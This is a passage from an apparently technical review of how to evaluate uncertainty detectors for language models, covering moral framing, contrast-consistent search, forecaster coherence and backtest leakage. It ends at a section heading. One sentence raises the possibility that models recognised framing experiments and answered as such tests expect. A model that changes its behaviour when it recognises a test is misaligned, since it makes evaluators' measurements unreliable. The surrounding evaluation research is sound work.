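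In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) applied the negation check to 16 models and 14 moral dilemmas. They counted a reply as endorsing an action if the model agreed that "they should" do it or disagreed that "they should not". Their Negation Sensitivity Index is the highest endorsement rate across wordings minus the lowest, so 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete reversal. Four small models endorsed the proposed action 24% of the time under the positive wording and 77% under the simple negation. They therefore disagreed with each wording about three-quarters of the time, as they would if they had ignored the word "not".

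The negation rule has an exception: someone who thinks an act is allowed but not required can reject both statements without contradicting themselves. Elkins and Chun had people code a sample of 198 responses, and only one expressed that view. But the coding also showed that the agree-or-disagree format overstated real endorsement by 38%, because it forces refusals and hedged replies into one of the two categories.

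Irrelevant changes to a moral case are harder to score. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, gave a model 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by diverting a trolley towards one other person. Some changed how to divert the trolley and others changed who the people were. The model recommended diverting it in 19 versions, gave no clear recommendation in 11, and recommended against diverting it in one, where the five were wealthy and the one was homeless. With only one response per version, we can't separate the effect of these details from ordinary variation between samples.

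Counting a changed verdict as an error also assumes that the changed details are morally irrelevant. Some versions put a sibling on the track or required deception to divert the trolley, and many people think those things matter. The check is safest with details that nobody would defend as relevant, such as the colour of the trolley.

Repeated asking differs from the other four checks because a model that samples its answers may reasonably vary them. It measures how much change to expect when the question stays the same, which the other checks need as a baseline.

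### Consistent answers and consistent scores

These checks can compare the model's answers or the detector's scores across wordings, and either can change while the other stays the same. Suppose a model answers "yes" to two wordings of a question, but the detector's uncertainty score rises from 0.2 to 0.7. Only the detector is inconsistent. If the answer instead changes from "yes" to "no" while the score stays at 0.1, the score is consistent but doesn't indicate that the answer is unstable.

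In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) measure how consistent confidence scores are without using correctness labels. Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the score across ten wordings of the instructions, counting only wordings that produce equivalent answers. Stability is the same calculation across sampled answers with the same meaning. Sensitivity measures how much more the score differs between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones. The table gives their results on science questions, averaged over models.

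| Method | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(IK) | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| The same, rescaled | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

P(IK) is perfectly stable only because it scores the question alone, so its score can't change with the answer. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier uses activations from the end of the answer, which makes it more sensitive but slightly less stable.

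The last two rows show a weakness in the measures. Rescaling moves the scores closer together without changing their order, so AUROC stays the same, but robustness rises from 0.94 to 0.99. The measures also give high values too easily. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, even a detector that returned 0 or 1 at random had a stability of 0.72. It would be better to compare the variation across wordings with the variation across questions. A score that varies by 0.02 between wordings is steady if it varies by 0.20 between questions, but mostly noise if it varies by only 0.03 between questions.

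### Training a probe on consistency alone

Researchers have also used consistency to build detectors. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without any labels:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Record the activations for both versions, and subtract each group's average so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
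3. Use a linear probe to turn the activations into p⁺, the probability that "Yes" is true, and p⁻, the probability that "No" is true.
4. Adjust the probe to minimise the average of this loss over all questions:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when either probability is zero, and it stops the probe from returning 0.5 for everything. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

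Averaged over five models and ten question sets, the probe's accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after adjusting for any bias towards one option, and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. The first probe's accuracy varied about half as much between prompt wordings as that of the models' own answers. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave higher accuracy, although they describe a way to choose it without labels.

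On value questions, the second term is a serious problem because it trains the probe away from expressing uncertainty. If p⁺ and p⁻ are both 0.5, as they should be for an evenly balanced question, the loss is 0.25, the highest possible for two probabilities that add up to 1. Burns and colleagues designed the method for questions with well-defined answers, where penalizing uncertainty makes sense.

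They argued that few features other than truth would satisfy these consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and do the reverse for the rest. Both terms would then be zero for every question, even though the probe detects mentions of animals rather than truth.

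The proof shows that such probes exist, not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the trained probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes followed her opinion. (They may only have detected whether her word matched the proposed answer, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.)

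They also compared the method with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most and doesn't use the consistency conditions. The two methods agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. This suggests that the probe finds whatever feature is most prominent and that the consistency conditions contribute little.

On value questions, many features satisfy the negation rule just as well as "this is right" does. Examples include "a conservative would agree with this" and the equivalent for any party, religion or fictional character that the model can imitate. Adding more logical rules wouldn't help much, because a coherent political outlook can satisfy those too.

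### What later unsupervised methods add

Wen and colleagues search for a set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization, scores a set of labels as

U = α × Σ log P(label | its example and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others. The method changes labels one at a time to raise U, and Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the result. On school maths and common misconceptions, this worked as well as training on the true labels. On the helpfulness of chatbot replies, it beat training on crowdsourced human labels.

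These results are much stronger than those of contrast-consistent search, and they show that coherence can sometimes recover what a model knows. But Wen and colleagues also built a task on which the method should fail, where the better of two poems was whichever mentioned the sun, and it did no better than guessing. The method finds standards that are already prominent in the model, and its labels can be perfectly coherent under the wrong standard.

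*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods, including contrast-consistent search and probes trained on easier questions. One set of political statements had labels for both factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning more closely than accuracy.

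In another experiment, which bears directly on value questions, Canavan and colleagues mixed right and wrong solutions to maths problems with normative political claims. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths solutions and middling scores to the political claims. They measured how much of the variance in the scores came from the maths solutions; 50% would mean that the scores were equally spread out on both. No unsupervised method, and none trained on easier questions, reached 60%, although some ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8.

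Those methods therefore assigned about as much confidence to a political opinion being true or false as they did to a sum. This was noticeable only because the experiment included maths for comparison. The mixture is artificial and only one model was tested, but the result shows that a method can rank checkable questions well and still give unjustified confidence on value questions.

### Are uncertainty methods only clustering?

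*Position*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that most uncertainty methods merely cluster a model's own outputs. Semantic entropy does this explicitly, while other methods link similar answers in a graph and estimate the number of groups. Clustering can show how similar the answers are but not whether they are correct, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a semantic entropy of zero. Uncertainty itself also has no ground truth to check the scores against.

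The argument is convincing for methods that sample answers, but weaker for P(True), which *Position* also counts as clustering. The evidence for including P(True) is a plot in which answers with high and low P(True) occupy different regions of the activations. This shows only that the activations contain information about P(True), as expected, since the model computes P(True) from them. *Position* exempts probes trained on correctness labels because those labels tie the score to something outside the model. Value questions have no such labels, so the exemption is of little use there.

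*Position* itself raises the best reply, which is that uncertainty describes a belief, not the truth, so a detector that reports high confidence in a firmly held false belief is accurate. *Position* answers that such a detector is useless for safety, which is right when the target is the chance of error. But on a value question, users could still benefit from knowing that the model would give the opposite answer if the wording changed slightly. The stability of the model's view is a legitimate target there, as long as nobody presents it as the chance of being right.

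A quantity that cannot be observed can still be tested, as Cronbach and Meehl showed using the example of anxiety. *Position* recommends testing detectors on tasks where a program can check the answers, and describes evaluation on open-ended creative writing as theoretically unsound. That is too strict if the detector's makers claim only to measure stability, because researchers can check stability by asking the question again.

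### Testing a detector against its own training target

If researchers test a semantic entropy probe against the spread of a model's answers to new questions, a good fit shows only that the probe predicts semantic entropy, not that semantic entropy measures what they want it to measure.

Suppose the probe's scores have a correlation of r with the spread, and the spread has a correlation of s with the intended target, such as the chance of error. The probe's correlation with the target can then be anywhere in the range

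rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

If r is 0.9 and s is 0.5, that range is 0.07 to 0.83. If s is 0, it is −0.44 to 0.44. If the fit is perfect (r = 1), the probe is exactly as good as the spread, but s is still unknown. Testing on more questions improves the estimate of r but gives no information about s.

Paraphrase checks can be circular in the same way. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) defines one confidence score as how often an answer recurs across rewordings, so checking that score against agreement across the same rewordings would only compare it with itself. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) pools its scores over several paraphrases to make them steadier. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but steadiness produced by pooling isn't independent evidence that the score measures uncertainty.

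If researchers claim that a detector measures how stable the model's view is, they should compare its score with the spread of the model's answers across rewordings. They should still choose wordings that were not used to train the detector or compute its score.

### What human confidence predicts

The psychologist Asher Koriat found that people tend to be more confident when they give the answer that most others give, even when that answer is wrong. He found the same pattern for attitudes and personal preferences, which have no right answer. In his account, people judge by drawing a few considerations from a largely shared pool, and their confidence reflects how consistently those considerations favour one side.

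If Koriat is right, human confidence is partly a measure of self-consistency and, like semantic entropy, fails to flag errors that are made consistently. This weakens the claim that a measure of consistency can't be a measure of uncertainty. It also means that a detector could correlate with human agreement simply because the model has learned the same considerations that people draw on.

In 2013, Benedetto De Martino and colleagues found that people choosing between two snacks more often chose the one they would pay more for when they were confident in their choice. In a 2016 follow-up led by Tomas Folke, people who saw the same options again were more likely to switch if they had been less confident the first time. Confidence therefore predicted how consistent people's choices were, even though neither snack was the correct choice.

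A retest must not add information, because new information can be a good reason to change confidence. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues on everyday moral conflicts, 3.9% of people who kept their verdict became more confident when they answered again without new information. Among those who kept their verdict after learning about other people's verdicts or certainty, 10% to 13% became more confident.

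If the detector works, the model's answers should change more often on questions to which the detector assigns high uncertainty. Asking the same question again is too easy a test, because the output probabilities are enough to calculate how often the answers will differ, without a detector. If the model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability p, two sampled answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p).

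Changing the wording makes the test harder. Let p vary between wordings, with an average of m. If a researcher picks two wordings at random and samples an answer to each, the answers differ with probability

2m(1 − m) = average of 2p(1 − p) + 2 × variance of p

Repeating one wording shows how much a model's answers vary at random, but the researcher has to change the wording to see how much they depend on it. For example, a model might answer "yes" to question A 95% of the time under every wording. On question B, it might always answer "yes" to half of the wordings and "no" to the other half.

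| Question | Answers differ, same wording | Answers differ, random wordings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| B | 0% | 50% |

B's output probabilities look completely certain under any single wording. A detector that measures how stable the model's answer is should still rate B as more uncertain than A from just one wording.

To run this test, researchers would record the detector's score for each value question under one wording, then ask the question in perhaps twenty other wordings, each in a separate conversation. They would check whether the detector predicts the changes across wordings better than the output probabilities do. They should also compare the detector with a text-only classifier, as in tests against human disagreement.

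### Confidence that moves with the framing

Recent experiments show that a model's stated confidence can change with irrelevant features of the prompt. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, careers and consumer law. They described the same odds either as a gain, such as an 80% chance of success, or as a loss, such as a 20% chance of not succeeding. Seven models recommended for or against the action, or answered "uncertain", and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

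The recommendation changed in 32.4% of pairs, almost always to or from "uncertain", and reversed between yes and no in only 0.6%. Stated confidence differed by 0.70 points on average, ignoring direction, and was 0.35 points higher under the loss framing. Random variation would raise confidence about as often as lower it, so it can't explain the 0.35-point difference. In a smaller experiment with three models, the recommendations also differed more between framings than between repeats of the same framing.

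The 0.70 average includes pairs in which the recommendation changed, so it doesn't necessarily show an error in the confidence scores. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain framing to "no" under the loss framing, and there's no reason a model's confidence should be the same for those two answers. Only the pairs with the same recommendation test the score without this problem. Three people rated 140 pairs of replies without seeing the scores and found no clear difference in how certain the writing sounded, so the stated confidence and the text evidently don't always change together.

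Putting the probabilities into one standard form reduced changes of recommendation from 34.2% to 6.7% in the smaller experiment, which suggests that their format caused most of the effect. A model may also have learned that framing experiments are supposed to show a difference between gains and losses, and acted accordingly, a possibility that *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) couldn't rule out. Test scenarios should therefore look as little like the textbook ones as possible.

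There is less evidence from moral cases. In the trolley experiment, the model's stated confidence averaged 8.33 out of 10 when Dasdan and colleagues varied how to divert the trolley, and 7.81 when they varied who the people were. They didn't test whether this difference could be due to chance.

Changing the prompt can also change what a model's confidence rating refers to. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models documents that contradicted facts they might know. On obscure facts, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.134 with whether they had known the answer beforehand. For one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the relationship between confidence and following the document reversed between prompt conditions, so pooling the conditions gave a correlation near zero. When told to use only the document, a model rated its confidence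 in the document, so comparing that rating with its confidence in its own knowledge doesn't test consistency.

All three studies measured the confidence that the model stated in writing. When a question is reworded, a probe's score might change without a change in the stated confidence, or the reverse. Researchers could test this by running a probe on Zhang and colleagues' paired prompts.

### Which failures refute a detector

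Whether an inconsistency refutes a detector depends on what its makers claim it measures.

| Claimed target | Failure that counts against the claim | Change that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | The score changes between equivalent wordings with the same answer | The score changes because the answer did |
| Distance from the right spread | The score changes while the model's answer probabilities stay the same | The score changes along with those probabilities |
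| Expected human split | The score changes between wordings on which people divide the same way | The score changes because people divide differently |
| Stability of the model's view | Answers with low uncertainty flip as often as those with high uncertainty | One answer with low uncertainty flips |

The change must also be large compared with the differences between questions, and the wordings must be equivalent. For the human split, the researcher must check that equivalence with people, since framing affects their answers too.

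Passing a paraphrase check is much weaker evidence than failing one. A detector that always returns 0.5 passes every check that requires the score to stay the same. A detector whose score depends only on the subject of the question usually passes too, because a paraphrase rarely changes the subject. If a sound detector passes a paraphrase check 95% of the time and the subject-only detector passes 99%, a pass is very slight evidence that the detector is the subject-only one.

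Researchers can make a pass more informative by including changes that should move the score. A constant score fails the retest because it can't predict which answers will flip when the question is reworded. A detector that only tracks the subject fails if researchers compare questions within one subject, such as twenty dilemmas about end-of-life care, where the model's answers change with the wording for some questions but not for others.

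## Forecasts checked for coherence now and against outcomes later

Researchers can't yet check a forecast about 2035 against the outcome, but they can check whether a model's probabilities for related events are consistent with each other. Once the outcomes are known, they can use them to test the forecasts and any detector that scored those forecasts.

### Coherence rules and the arbitrage score

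Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built an automatic test from ten rules that probabilities must obey whatever happens:

1. Collect yes-or-no questions about future events from prediction sites, or have a language model write them from news articles.
2. Have a language model write related questions, such as the negation of one question or a combination of two, and discard any that don't fit the rule.
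3. Ask the forecasting model each question separately.
4. Measure how badly its probabilities break the rule.

Five of the rules show the range:

| Rule | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) |

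One way to measure a violation is to imagine a trader who bets against the model. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 that a party will win an election and 0.5 that it won't. By those probabilities, a ticket that pays 1 if the party wins is worth 0.60, and a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't is worth 0.50. The trader sells the model both tickets for 1.10 and has to pay out 1 on exactly one of them, for a certain profit of 0.10. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no such certain profit is possible.

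Paleka and colleagues use a slightly different bet for their arbitrage score. A trader who moves the probability of an event from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. In the election example, the best move is to about 0.55 for winning and 0.45 for not winning, which earns about 0.01 either way. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that is 0.10 away from 1, but they score 0.057 because the first implies an 11% chance of the party not winning and the second a 1% chance, a much larger proportional disagreement.

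A score of 0.01 or more counts as a violation. By that standard, o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke the negation rule on 58% of the questions from prediction sites and the paraphrase rule on 56%.

### Do coherent models forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues compared these scores with the Brier scores of eight language models, prompted in different ways, on events after the models' training data ended. They left out any forecaster that did worse than always answering 50%. A positive correlation in the table means that less coherent forecasters were also less accurate.

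| Rule | Questions from prediction sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rule did well on both sets of questions, so its result probably isn't just chance from testing ten rules. The negation rule, the easiest to explain and test, failed on the news questions. Better models tend to be better at everything, so the combined score also has to predict Brier scores better than a simple measure of general ability does. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, only slightly below the combined arbitrage score. A second measure of violations, based on standard deviations, did better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

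All these events resolved within months. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so nobody can yet say whether the relationship holds for longer forecasts.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, checked every rule at once. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed share and asked separately for the probability of each of 14 events, such as the next return falling in a given range. They then used a linear program to find the largest profit a trader could guarantee per unit staked. The election example would score 0.05, because the trader stakes 1 on each of two tickets to gain 0.10.

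The scores ran from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A score of 0.199 is as bad as giving an event and its negation probabilities that add up to 1.4. Ranking the models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and just 32 of the 105 pairs of models were clearly different. Some models may also have seen the returns in training. A model that had memorized the outcomes would be both accurate and coherent, which would raise the correlation.

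Coherence also depended heavily on the prompt. Irrelevant details made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts up to about ten times less coherent, and adding a real news headline about the company also reduced their coherence. A drop in coherence therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has less information.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) collected forecasts on live prediction-market events and checked them for coherence, for example whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to 1. All the models it checked scored between 0.993 and 0.996 out of 1, so the check couldn't distinguish between them. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest coherence score, but its Brier score of 0.303 was the worst of 23 models, and worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

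### Why coherence isn't accuracy

A forecaster who always repeats base rates passes every coherence check, because frequencies taken from one set of records obey the laws of probability. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave in which 100 cardinals elect one of themselves as pope. A base-rate forecaster gives each cardinal 1%. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and splits the remaining 50% among the other 95.

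| Forecaster | Guaranteed profit for a trader | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Better informed | 0 | 0.010 | 0.0085 |

Both forecasters are coherent, and calibration favours the one who knows nothing about the candidates. Only the Brier score favours the other.

Making forecasts coherent doesn't reliably make them accurate either. In their 2024 paper, Paleka and colleagues replaced each of a model's forecasts with the probability the imaginary trader would have chosen after comparing that forecast with the forecasts for related questions. The new forecasts came closer to obeying the rules used to correct them, but didn't reliably improve on other rules or on Brier score. The election example suggests why. Moving 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45 improves the total logarithmic score by about 0.01 whoever wins, while learning who will win would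 improve it by more than 1.

These studies checked probabilities that models stated, but researchers could apply the same rules to a probe. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether a party will win and "no" when asked whether it will fail to win. It has made the same claim twice, so a probe for the chance of error should give both answers the same score. This would be a poor test of a probe trained by contrast-consistent search, which already uses the negation rule.

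### Waiting for outcomes

The most trustworthy test is to record forecasts and detector scores before the events and compare them with the outcomes afterwards. This requires many events. If 80 of 100 forecasts made at 80% come true, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, and the 95% margin is about 8 points either way, so the true rate could easily be 73% or 87%. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes about 1,500 forecasts, all made at 80%.

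That calculation assumes independent outcomes, but one election or recession can decide many questions at once. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of just 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, and the margin for 100 forecasts goes from 8 points to 26. Paleka and colleagues (2025) describe a consequence for rankings. A model that treats one side's victory as certain, and bases all its other forecasts on it, will look very accurate if that side wins. If researchers test many models, the top-ranked one may well be an overconfident model that got lucky.

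Forecasts can be checked sooner against a later market price than against the outcome. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) finds in simulations that a price from between the forecast and the resolution sometimes has advantages over the outcome as a training label. An event with a 70% chance still ends as 0 or 1, while a good market would price it near 0.7, so prices are less noisy. But a price is a proxy that includes the crowd's mistakes, and a model with web search may have copied it.

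### Testing on past events

Researchers who don't want to wait for outcomes use backtests, in which a model forecasts past events as if from an earlier date. The danger is leakage, where information from after that date reaches the model.

The most obvious source of leakage is the training data. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore later knowledge fails, because models can't reliably judge when a piece of information became available. Search engines also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020 and got pages about American electoral politics, which the phrase became associated with only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

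Even a little leakage can distort the score a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as pulling the forecast towards the outcome. If a forecast without leakage is 0.6 and the event happens, the squared error is 0.16. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 0.8, cuts the error to 0.04, which is 75% of the reduction that knowing the outcome would give.

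Leakage occurs when a model has memorised the outcomes it is asked to forecast. The usual check compares the model's accuracy on events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only events after each model's cutoff, which it can't have memorised. Four of the five still did better on the earlier events, so the check indicated leakage where there was none. Models can legitimately do better on events soon after their cutoff because their training data are more informative about the months close to it. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone, however many are collected, can't distinguish this advantage from leakage.

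One proposed remedy is to look for a sudden jump in error at the training cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memory of outcomes stops abruptly. Another is to subtract the change seen in a comparable model whose training ended before any of the events.

A detector that is useless on future events can still score well in a backtest if the model saw some of the outcomes in training. Suppose a model remembers half of the outcomes and gets those all right, and guesses the rest with 60% accuracy. A probe that only detects whether the model remembers the outcome has an AUROC of 0.81 on these questions. On real future events, the model has no outcomes to remember, and the probe's AUROC falls to 0.50. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) provides some evidence that confidence can be distinct from memorisation. In its financial forecasts, a measure of memorisation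 and a measure of the model's inner confidence accounted for different parts of performance.

### Questions that resolve cleanly and soon

Tests against outcomes can use only resolved questions, which differ from unresolved ones. Take 100 questions of the form "Will this country have a civil war before 2036?", each with a 30% chance of "yes". By 2026, the only resolved questions are those where war has already broken out, so their answers are all "yes". A model that sensibly gave each question a 30% chance now looks badly calibrated, and a detector that rated the model's "no" answers as fairly safe looks unreliable too.

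Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published backtest were included only because they resolved early, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for a forecaster who knew the test date. They propose including a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

That removes the bias towards "yes" but leaves a bias towards short-term, well-defined events. In one version of the benchmark ForecastBench, about half of the 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. Prediction sites lean towards sport, cryptocurrency and American politics. If a detector works on questions about next week's football, that is real evidence in its favour, but we learn little about how it would do on electric car sales in 2035.

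### Confidence in a probability

A model might give a 50% chance both to a share index closing next Friday on a number ending in an even digit and to a parliament passing a bill the model has no information about. Hardly any information available before Friday should change the first forecast, but a page about the bill's supporters might move the second to 90% or 10%.

A probe trained on right and wrong answers estimates the chance of error, which is 50% for both the forecast about the digit and the forecast about the bill. If the model's stated probabilities are already good, such a probe adds little. A detector would add something new if it could distinguish the two forecasts, and researchers can test for this by checking how much each forecast changes when the model gets new evidence.

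The detector can help to predict how much of a forecast's movement will come from a given piece of evidence, or by a given date, but not the average total, which depends only on the starting forecast. Suppose news about the bill is equally likely to move the forecast from 0.5 to 0.9 or to 0.1. The squared movement is 0.4² = 0.16, and the uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), also falls by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed that the two are equal on average for a coherent forecaster, and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses this result to test AI agents. The squared movements of a coherent forecast that starts at 50%, whether it concerns the digit or the bill, must therefore add up to 0.25 on average by the time the event resolves.

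A detector also shouldn't be able to predict the direction in which a forecast will change. If the information already available to the model shows that its forecast will rise, the forecast should already be higher. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test that needs no outcomes. It regresses the change in a model's belief during reasoning on its initial belief. The slope should be zero. If forecasts that start at 0.8 rise to 0.85 on average and those that start at 0.2 fall to 0.15, the slope is 0.17, which means that reasoning tends to reinforce the model's initial belief.

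He and colleagues found positive slopes across many models, on both forecasts and value-laden questions. Where outcomes were known, steeper slopes went with worse Brier scores. The team used a language model to extract the beliefs from the text, which adds noise. But random error in the starting belief lowers the slope, so it can't explain the positive slopes.

Researchers could test a detector on forecasts that all lie near 50% by recording its scores, giving the model a week of news about each event, and asking for new forecasts. Forecasts with higher uncertainty scores should change more, and the detector should predict these changes better than simple measures such as the time left until the event. Asking again without the news would show how much the forecasts vary by chance. Because the test doesn't depend on outcomes, it would also work on value questions, with arguments in place of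 news. A pass would show that the detector predicts how persuadable the model is, but a gullible model also changes its answers a lot in response to bad evidence.

### Probes on forecasting models

Few researchers have tested probes on forecasts. The most direct study, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), mainly uses an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast. The model reads news articles, answers questions such as which court will hold a hearing, and states its confidence. The probes predict from its activations whether the answer will turn out right. The table also includes two general-purpose models.

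| Model | AUROC: probe | AUROC: stated confidence | Calibration error: probe | Calibration error: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

On the forecasting model, the probe is better calibrated than the model's stated confidence but ranks answers no better. Rescaling the stated confidence might have closed the calibration gap. In a separate experiment on maths problems, rescaled confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe for a model trained to state its confidence well. The probe's ranking advantage on GLM-4.5-Air is more convincing, because it remained after Sarfati and colleagues removed cases in which the model had already written a probability in its reasoning. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage that remained after a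 similar check could be due to chance.

A probe could also do fairly well by detecting whether the articles contain the answer. The forecasting model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when they did and on 26% to 33% when they didn't. If the articles contain the answer to a tenth of the questions, a probe that detected nothing else would have an AUROC of about 0.62, which would explain some but not all of the 0.756.

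Sarfati and colleagues also changed the evidence in 1,792 cases by removing one article or adding a fake one. The sizes of the resulting changes in the probe's score and the stated probability had a correlation of 0.57, and the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the forecast but not the written reasoning, and the probe's score still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 79% of them. This is good evidence that the probe responds to more than the wording of the reasoning.

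The experiment doesn't show that the probe measures confidence in a probability, because it measured both changes after the evidence had changed. Researchers could test this by running the experiment in reverse. They would record the probe's score with an article missing, put the article back, and check whether the score had predicted how far the forecast would move.

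## Familiarity mistaken for correctness

A detector can do well on questions with an answer key just by measuring familiarity, or how well training has prepared the model for a subject. Language models are trained on far more text about Marie Curie than about any Victorian parish clerk, and they answer more questions about her correctly. Familiar subjects and correct answers therefore tend to occur together in an ordinary test set, so a detector that measures only familiarity will appear to measure correctness.

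Suppose a model answers 50 questions about familiar people and gets 40 right, then answers 50 about unfamiliar people and gets 10 right. A detector gives every answer about familiar people the same low uncertainty score and every answer about unfamiliar people the same high one. If we pair each right answer with each wrong one, the detector gives the wrong answer the higher score in 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and ties in another 32%. Ties count half, so its AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, which is respectable compared with the trivia results. Within either group, its AUROC is 0.50.

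Response length can inflate a detector's score in much the same way, but researchers can measure length by counting words. Familiarity is harder to measure because it depends on training data that developers rarely publish.

### Recognising a name

People have a similar problem. Psychologists use the term "feeling of knowing" for the sense that one could recall an answer. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) summarises Koriat's 1993 account, in which this feeling depends on how much information comes to mind and how accessible and vivid it is. Wrong information can also be plentiful, accessible and vivid. Someone who has read a lot about Australia may feel sure that Sydney is the capital because the name comes to mind at once.

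*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports signs of name recognition inside language models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations with a few features from a large dictionary. Across all four types, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The unknown-name feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". When they strengthened the known-name feature, a model that had declined to answer a question about an invented player made up an answer instead.

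They also looked for a feature that predicts errors. After leaving out refusals, they found one whose activation near the end of the prompt separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. It is also active on text about undisclosed or unknown facts, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. This makes it a plausible uncertainty feature. But the comparison didn't hold familiarity constant, and the wrong answers probably included more unfamiliar names, so some of the 0.732 may come from name recognition.

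### Errors about familiar people

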